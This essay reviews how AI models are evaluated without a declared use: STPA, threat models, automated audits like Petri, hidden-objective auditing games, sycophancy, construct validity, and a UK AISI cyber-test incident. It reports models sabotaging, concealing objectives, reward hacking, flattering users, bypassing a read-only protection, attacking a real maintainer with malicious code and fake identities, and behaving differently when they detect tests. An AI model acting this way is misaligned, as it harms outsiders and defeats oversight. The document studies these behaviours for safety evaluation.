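An STPA analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when it is needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong moment, or applied for the wrong length of time. Finally the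 analyst works out how each of these could happen.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside an imaginary AI company. One of the losses it considers is people losing control of the company's own software, and one of the hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. A safety team can shut the agent down, but that doesn't help if the command comes after the damage. The team might see the problem but have to wait for the company's procedures, or the warning might sit in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's work after a session has finished, so engineers may have accepted the code before any warning arrives. No single part has to fail in these scenarios, as in the accidents Leveson describes, and testing the model alone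 would not reveal them.

STPA begins without a declared use, but an analyst needs to know a good deal about the deployment to model the control structure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* makes clear that the diagram has to cover the full structure and how each component interacts with the rest. For a coding agent, this includes what the agent can change, who reviews its code, who may stop it and how fast warnings travel. Carlucci and colleagues built their diagram from public documents and filled the gaps with assumptions. When they applied a related method to the same documents, they found a named authority that could expand a deployment, but none that could cut it back. They stress that companies may have such an authority and not disclose it.

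They also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because the data are not public. They say other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Goal-free evaluators had much the same problem with consistency.

An analyst needs to know about access and supervision more than about purpose. The diagram might look the same whether the agent was repairing a payroll program or speeding up a search engine. A public chatbot would be much harder to draw because its users can connect it to whatever they like. The analyst could draw only the parts the developer controls.

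### Whether a threat model is a purpose in disguise

A sceptic could object that these assessors have declared a use after all. Testing whether a model would help a gang black out a city means testing it for a purpose, even though no developer would advertise that purpose.

The objection is partly right. A threat model can cause the same tunnel vision as stated goals, since someone who has spent months building a mock electricity network will notice what the AI model does to electricity networks and may miss its other effects. The threat model also includes assumptions about context, such as what the gang knows and which tools it has, so Dobbe and Khlaaf can fairly say that the assessment depends on one.

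But the developer does not have to declare a purpose for the model. The assessor chooses the threat model to inform a decision about whether to release the model and on what terms, so the threat model belongs to the purpose of the evaluation. An assessor can add more threat models without changing what the model is for, and can keep using them when the developer changes its marketing. Threat models of misalignment may involve no ill-intentioned user, which makes them hard to interpret as anyone's purpose in disguise.

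A threat model also narrows the assessment less than a declared use that is enforced would, because examining the gang's plan does not rule out other harms.

The method therefore leaves out many harms, some deliberately. Shevlane and colleagues excluded harm from models that do important tasks badly, because assessors could already test a model's accuracy at a particular task. Assessing the risk of a wrong dose in a discharge letter, for example, still requires a declared use. They also excluded *structural* risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, because tests of a model reveal less about them. An example might be thousands of firms making the same mistake in the same week because they all rely on one model.

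Assessments that start from a harm can also miss small harms that add up. If a chatbot's bad advice costs one in 50 of a billion users $100 each, the total is $2 billion. That is twice the threshold Barrett and colleagues set for severe harm, but their threshold applies only to losses from a single incident. An assessment can also miss harms that span two categories. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's framework treats misuse and misalignment separately and does not cover a case that combines them, such as a criminal whose AI agent goes further than the criminal wanted.

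The hardest omissions to deal with are threats that nobody has thought of. The seventh of Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Tests against the listed threats cannot establish this, because a threat missing from the list has no test. Shevlane and colleagues expected this problem to grow as models became more capable, since a very capable model might find a way to cause harm that no assessor had imagined.

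## Open-ended testing for effects nobody specified

Developers use *open-ended testing*, a search for unexpected behaviour, to look for threats missing from their lists. It is the AI practice closest to goal-free evaluation. An investigator puts a model in many different situations, records what it does, judges whether any of it is bad, and follows up whatever looks odd. People can do this by hand, but a general-purpose model produces far more output than they have time to read, so developers increasingly use other AI models as investigators.

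### How an automated audit runs

One widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, to give people outside the company more reason to trust the results.

An audit begins with a *seed*, a short description of a situation to explore. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, describes a library of more than 170 seeds. One tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. From that seed, an *auditor* model invents the user, writes background instructions for the *target* (the model under test) and starts a conversation. The auditor makes up the contents of any file the target tries to open, and it can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the target pushes back.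 By default, the auditor has to stop after 30 turns.

A third model, the *judge*, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. The dimensions range from specific ones, such as unprompted *sycophancy* (flattering or agreeing with the user too much), to broad ones, such as "concerning" and "admirable". Researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read themselves.

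Follow-up experiments can matter more than the scores. When Anthropic first ran Petri, on 14 models with 111 seeds, some models working inside a fictional organisation tried to report its wrongdoing without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models generally reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or if the organisation's leaders were not involved. Some even tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They may have been reacting to a familiar kind of story more than to any harm, and counting how often they reported fraud would not have revealed this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described frontier models coaching whistleblowers.

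An earlier auditing agent at Anthropic found that conversations with Claude tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. This effect is odder, and it is hard to imagine anyone planning a test for it.

Petri is less open-ended than these examples suggest. Its auditor can ignore what the target is for, as Scriven's evaluator would, but the seed specifies what kind of trouble to look for. People write the seeds before the audit, whereas a goal-free evaluator forms hypotheses after watching the programme. The openness comes mostly from the variety of the seeds and from the people who read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, and recommends brainstorming about behaviours, including ones that are not yet plausible.

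### Finding something that somebody hid

The trials of goal-free evaluation did not show how much an evaluator misses. AI researchers can partly measure this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking people who don't know about it to find out what is wrong.

Marks and colleagues ran such an *auditing game* in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it has flaws that the language model can exploit at the user's expense. Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method then investigated the language model for anything concerning.

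Three of the teams had access to the model's weights and training data. They found the objective through a mixture of searching the data, examining the model's internal workings and prompting it in ways that got around its concealment. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

Scriven's screener hides what a programme's makers intend, because Scriven thought that knowing the goals narrows what evaluators notice. Marks and colleagues hid the objective the model actually had, so that they could check whether the auditing teams found it. Their game did not test Scriven's claim, which would have required another group who knew what the model's developer intended. The teams also had a good reason to keep looking when they found nothing at first, since they were playing a game that somebody had set up, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model can't be sure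 there is anything to find.

People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that played the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, though a person had to read many of its transcripts.

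A useful audit must also avoid false positives. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two.

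The automated auditor identified only one saboteur on its own. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these did not appear in its summary report or raise the average scores, because all five models showed much other misbehaviour. The human found these examples by reading the most suspicious transcripts. Those with high scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior" were particularly useful, which supports including at least one criterion that does not name a particular harm.

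This was a fairly easy test. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and one stated in its private reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The researcher, who co-authored the study, plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced person might have done worse.

Hidden behaviours are much harder to find when models have learned not to reveal them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, even though it could submit ten guesses. The best tool, which used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%, so varying the situations seems worthwhile. On the models that were hardest to audit, the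 average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

### What auditors overlook and what they invent

*AuditBench* also includes a measurement of tunnel vision, which the trials of goal-free evaluation never produced. Some investigators could read summaries of conversations from an early version of Petri, whose seeds were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. Compared with investigators without the summaries, they were better at spotting a model that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts instead of 17) but worse at spotting a model that withheld information to protect animals (37 attempts instead of 60). They did slightly worse overall.

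Sheshadri and colleagues explain that investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others. Half of these investigators used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Scriven made much the same complaint about evaluators who know a programme's goals. The study tested AI investigators given hints about possible faults, so it supports his claim about people and goals only by analogy, but it does show that extra information can make a search worse.

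More information can also make an auditor better at eliciting one particular behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had Petri look for *reward hacking*, which here meant using an improper shortcut to "complete" an impossible coding task. They gave some auditors transcripts of the target attempting a related test, along with that test's abstract. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the effect remained when they supplied only the abstract. Giving auditors a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score instead, in one pairing from 4.8 to 1.3. The same model could therefore score low or high for reward hacking depending on what its auditor had read.

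Repeating an audit does not necessarily confirm or refute its findings. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor by default improvises the data, the user and the surrounding software differently each time, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare.

An auditor may also report faults that don't exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for conversations that a judge found concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming results by pressing models to confess. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models without hidden faults in the training. An auditor rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to overstate them, unlike Stake's evaluators, who wanted to please their clients.

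### The update that users liked

The best-known failure of planned tests at an AI company came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company missed these problems.

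OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before release, the update did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and decided to launch.

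The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's background instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers try certain updates early.

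The episode is good evidence that people can notice something that planned metrics miss, but weaker evidence that companies should usually act on such impressions. The testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style but had not diagnosed sycophancy. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt this way at every launch, overruling them was less careless than it looks in hindsight.

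The sycophancy in GPT-4o is also a poor example of an effect nobody had specified, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. A goal-based evaluator who tested every part of that document might well have caught the problem. OpenAI had stated the right goal but failed to measure whether the model met it, which Tyler would have recognised as a fault in the evaluation rather than in having goals.

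Scriven's distinction between wants and needs helps explain why the user trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem. Someone about to quit a job in anger may want approval but need someone to challenge the decision. The trial measured what people wanted, as did the ratings that helped cause the problem.

### When to stop looking

Unlike a fixed list of tests, a search for unexpected effects has no natural end. Most audits stop when they reach a set limit on time or length, whether or not there is anything left to find. Petri's auditor stops after 30 turns, the researcher hunting saboteurs had two hours, and the *AuditBench* investigators had 25,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models produce.

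An auditor could instead keep testing until new seeds stop revealing new behaviours. This is sensible, but if the new seeds resemble the old ones, they may reveal nothing new no matter how many behaviours remain undiscovered.

Auditors can estimate how many problems they have missed by using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one auditor finds 20 distinct problems, another finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. If the auditors worked independently and every problem was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. But two AI auditors that learned from similar text will probably notice and overlook the same things. Their lists will then overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

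Rare behaviour is a problem even for a large audit. If a model does something bad in a fraction *r* of conversations, and an auditor samples *n* conversations at random, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A random sample of 2,100 conversations has about an 81% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. An auditor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

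Auditors find more problems by steering tests towards situations likely to produce bad behaviour than by sampling at random. Treutlein and colleagues caught models that committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of the ordinary coding work they were tested on. But steering makes the absolute frequencies uninformative. Anthropic warns that scores from Petri, its auditing tool, are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seed instructions invite each behaviour.

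A clean audit is more reassuring when the method is more likely to find a problem that exists. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault before the audit, and the method never flags a sound model. If the method detects 70% of such faults, a clean result reduces the chance to about 3%. If it detects only 22%, roughly the average on the most difficult *AuditBench* models, a clean result reduces it only to about 8%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for a newly trained commercial model, because researchers can measure detection only for faults they planted, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident.

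A clean result is even less informative when a model recognises the test, since it may then behave better than usual. After Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter for implausible details, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47%. But the opportunities for misconduct also became less conspicuous, and some models failed to notice them, so the more realistic audit sometimes showed less about whether a model would misbehave.

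Another way to make tests more realistic is to base them on actual use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside the software and instructions of a real product. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions off partway and let an auditor continue them. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge model picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the originals 43%, and scenarios that Petri's auditor built from scratch 29%. An auditor can test this way without a declared purpose from the developer, but needs to know something about how people use the model.

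In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives its alignment assessment as one of four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The other three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the training that the current models received. These three are reasons to think a hidden fault is unlikely even before considering the assessment, and they matter more when the assessment is less able to find one.

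### Who decides that a behaviour is bad

A search can show that a model does something strange, but people still have to decide whether it matters. When models tried to report wrongdoing, Anthropic acknowledged that this might prevent serious harm, but considered it generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation and may leak private information by mistake. A journalist or a defrauded customer might weigh these considerations differently. Once people have made such a decision, Petri's judge can apply it to thousands of transcripts.

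Judge models also sometimes disagree about what they read. In experiments by Slater and colleagues, agreement among three judges on how badly a target had behaved was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Lim and Neo looked for *overeagerness*, meaning actions beyond what a reasonable user would expect from a model pursuing the user's own goal. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", and the auditors checked whether the model started making changes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models. Some programmers would welcome finding the slow code already fixed and others would object, so the judge needed a rule to classify the change as overreach. The rule was that asking a question does not give the model permission to make changes.

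A developer can publish rules of this kind for all uses in a *behaviour specification*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under a specification that discourages sycophancy, praising a hopeless business plan is a fault, whether the user is a student, a shopkeeper or a novelist. Without the specification, an auditor reading the transcript might record the praise as friendliness. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers have "internalized" the Model Spec, so it probably influences even their sense that something is slightly off.

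An audit that uses a specification in this way is no longer goal-free, because the auditor checks whether the model behaves as the developer wants, even though the developer has declared no use for it. Alkin described goal-free evaluators as people with broader goals than the programme's own, a description that fits such an auditor better than it fits most of the evaluators he had in mind.

Judging a model by its developer's stated goals has the usual disadvantage that the developer wrote the standard. If OpenAI deleted the passage about sycophancy from its goals, a model that flattered everyone would pass. Its effects on users' mental health would not change, so an auditor who started from people's needs could still object.

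The auditor also needs another way to judge behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a drift into spiritual language may be harmless, or it may be bad for a user who is losing touch with reality, and a rule against deception or weapons doesn't help the auditor decide which. The auditor can judge the behaviour by needs instead, or report it as odd and leave the developer to decide. The developer can then record its decision for the next audit.

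In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a model had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and it could either stop or remove the protection. The user might have wanted the protection removed. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing the protection, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued. The prohibition turned a doubtful case into a clear breach, and without it the auditors could not have learned that Kimi K3 would sometimes break an explicit rule.

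Conflicts within a specification are harder to resolve, because adding more detail does not necessarily help. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had designed ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. Support and honesty conflict, for example, when a user shares a bad poem the day after a funeral. OpenAI also tests for an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the people who give a model instructions. This helps when a company and its customer want different things, but not in the case of the poem, where the conversation involves only one person. An auditor can report how often and how consistently the model favored support over honesty, but has no basis for marking either answer wrong until someone decides which quality should take priority.

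## Whether results obtained outside any use predict what happens in use

Suppose a developer decides that its model should put honesty first when a user shares a bad poem, and then finds that the model breaks this rule in 2% of test conversations. The developer can use the rule to tell which answers are wrong, but it still does not know how often real users will get wrong answers. Its testers wrote the conversations, and people who have actually written a poem may ask about it quite differently.

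### What a score is evidence for

Educational testers treat this as a problem of *validity*. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, no test is valid in itself. A school district's reading test may be good evidence of how much a class improved over the year but poor evidence of which teachers deserve a pay rise, since a class's scores also depend on which students are in it. Using the scores to set pay would require separate support for that interpretation.

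The "use" in the definition is the use of the scores, so it concerns the purpose of the evaluation rather than the purpose of the system being tested. An evaluator could defend a chemistry test as a way to decide whether a model needs a filter, without knowing what anyone plans to do with the model. But people often interpret AI test scores as predictions of how a model will behave in use, and an evaluator needs evidence about the model's use to support such a prediction.

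Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly, so testers choose tasks that stand in for them. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

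About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give harmlessness as one example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 27% of the benchmarks, the makers chose at least some tasks because they were readily available, and for only 17% did they sample any at random. Just over half of the articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

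Two of the review's examples show how a score can fail to predict performance even on a closely related task. AIME is an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. On GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into the training data.

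The percentages are a rough guide. Two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, which include many of the most important safety tests. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment.

Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers choose a sample of tasks that represents the whole range of relevant tasks. Test makers can describe and sample that range for school arithmetic, but for harmlessness in a general-purpose model, the range is everything users will ask. This is the scope that Wang and colleagues complained was missing.

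### The same advice for different people

A declared use can still leave out information that an evaluation needs. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) studies advice on health and personal finance, where the topic is clear but the person asking may be almost anyone.

They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions that people could ask without revealing anything about themselves. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Each client's profile listed 14 facts, including income and debt.

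GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it could read.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
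|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance | 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The figures are approximate. On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so for the most vulnerable clients the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable.

Real users might prevent this by describing their circumstances. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts from two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked possible facts by how much they mattered to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two groups largely agreed, with an average of 4.5 of their top five facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance.

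The extra facts raised the most vulnerable clients' ratings from 3 to almost 4, but their ratings with and without the full profile still differed by about one point.

Both versions of the judge already had the topic of the questions, which was health or money. If a company had declared "financial advice" as the system's purpose, that would have given the judge without the profile no new information. Its rating would presumably have been just as wrong for a client in serious debt, because it lacked information about the client. A rating for a generic user was about right, or slightly too cautious, for people with few problems, so how badly it misleads overall depends on how many users are vulnerable.

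The size of the gap is uncertain because no human experts checked the judge's ratings. A profile that describes a client's debts and illness may also bias the judge towards finding danger in an answer and scoring it lower. Kempermann and colleagues find it reassuring that the pattern held for all three models in both domains, but the same judge rated every answer, so this does not rule out such a bias. The study also looked at single answers, whereas a chatbot can ask a follow-up question or remember an earlier conversation.

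### A test on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, obtained an alarming result under conditions it had deliberately made different from ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Seven models attempted it, in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

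In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

This result shows that Mythos 5 can do such things without being told to, and sometimes does, although one well-documented run would have been enough to show this.

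Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine out of 43 runs, or about 21%, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope. These runs show that the model can do this, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. The challenge was very hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so that the agent believed it could not succeed without exceeding its task. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

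Switching off the filters was reasonable for the test's original purpose, since a determined attacker may find a way around them. However, the finding that attracted attention was about what Mythos 5 tended to do, which AISI had not designed the test to measure. Filters might have blocked some of the actions in a released product, so the result is better evidence about the model than about a system that includes the filters.

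AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in the configurations it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models, because the test resembled real use more closely for its invited customers than for the general public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the version for general release.

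### What a model says and what it does

AISI then ran follow-up experiments in which software simulated the internet's responses, so nobody outside could be affected. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the original task from a point just before the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

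After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked directly, saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Even so, an evaluator who had tested Mythos 5 with a questionnaire about acceptable conduct would have been badly mistaken about what it would do in the middle of a long task.

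The researchers also built 100 new simulated challenges to test whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning supports different predictions, which an evaluator who recorded only the scores would miss. When the models held back, Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5 might well attack if a later test or a real network removed those obstacles.

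The incident allows a crude comparison between simulated and live results. On the live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of 35 runs and Mythos 5 in nine of 43, so the simulation ranked the two models correctly. The simulated rate was much further off for Mythos 5, although the live rate is a different measure because it includes any unsanctioned action. The simulated runs also began with a record of failed attempts, which may have made an attack more likely. Because the researchers modelled the scenarios on the incident, the correct ranking is weaker evidence that simulations predict live behaviour than a correct forecast would have been.

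### When a model recognises the test

Artificial tests contain clues that they are tests. A simulated website has to respond to every request the agent makes, and one implausible response may reveal that it is fake. In AISI's simulations, models examined security certificates and the sources of software packages to determine whether they had reached the real GitHub. A scenario can also look suspicious because it offers a convenient opportunity to misbehave, and the model's training data may describe similar tests.

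Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse than usual as well as better. If the model takes the people in a scenario to be fictional, it may do things to them that it would not do to real people, and the test will then overstate the danger.

AISI found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra stated in its private reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's later models, which had the low attack rates, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

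If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs and never suspects a test, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3% of such situations. But if the model recognised 90 of the runs as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other ten runs are informative. At the same confidence level, those ten are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 26%.

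Evaluators cannot easily identify those ten runs, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), quotes the company's figures for its automated audits. A judge found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

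cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair. An assessor could live with a model that recognises every test if it behaved the same way regardless. AISI has at least begun to measure recognition alongside misconduct. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined four models for both their propensity to sabotage safety research and their ability to tell an evaluation from deployment.

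Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to ignore misconduct when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 also described the real maintainer as simulated. It often inferred this from facts that proved nothing, such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", since the faulty inferences they saw all favoured carrying on with the task.

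Evaluators can make a test harder for an AI system to recognise by connecting it to the real world, as AISI did when it left internet access on, but failures during the test then affect real people. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring reduces the danger, but if a monitor blocks an action, the evaluator can't see what would have happened next.

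### Observed use in place of declared use

Evaluators can also base tests on what people already do with AI, as Lim and Neo did with coding sessions. In 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that a system be evaluated in three layers: its capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on society. They wanted the second layer to include tests in a concrete application, such as in a hospital, and warned that real use often deviates from intended use. Much less was known then about how people used AI, so testers would have had to imagine an application for a model that had none. Developers with hundreds of millions of users can now observe how people use their models.

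Researchers have several ways to study how people use chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, so that no person had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. The *WildChat* project collected a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Outsiders can study those conversations directly, but people who accept such an offer may not be typical users.

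The categories in such studies are too broad to supply the use distribution in the formula for expected harm. Marketing and phishing emails both count as writing, for example, and a question about debt looks much the same whether the person asking has savings or is about to lose their home. These studies are more useful for deciding what to test. An assessor who learns that practical guidance is common has a good reason to test it thoroughly, even if no developer declared it as a purpose.

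A tester can also use real conversations directly, usually by giving the new model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, having it write the next reply, and having a grader check that reply for faults. If the conversations are a random sample, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use, so no one has to list the uses or estimate their shares.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this idea to OpenAI's GPT-5 series and, unusually, checks the forecasts. The researchers used ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed by software, to predict how often each new model would misbehave after release. They then compared the predictions with the rates in actual use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made the predictions without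 knowing the outcomes, so they could not adjust the method to fit. They also examined where the errors came from, and whether models are less likely to identify tests as tests when they are built from real conversations rather than written by hand.

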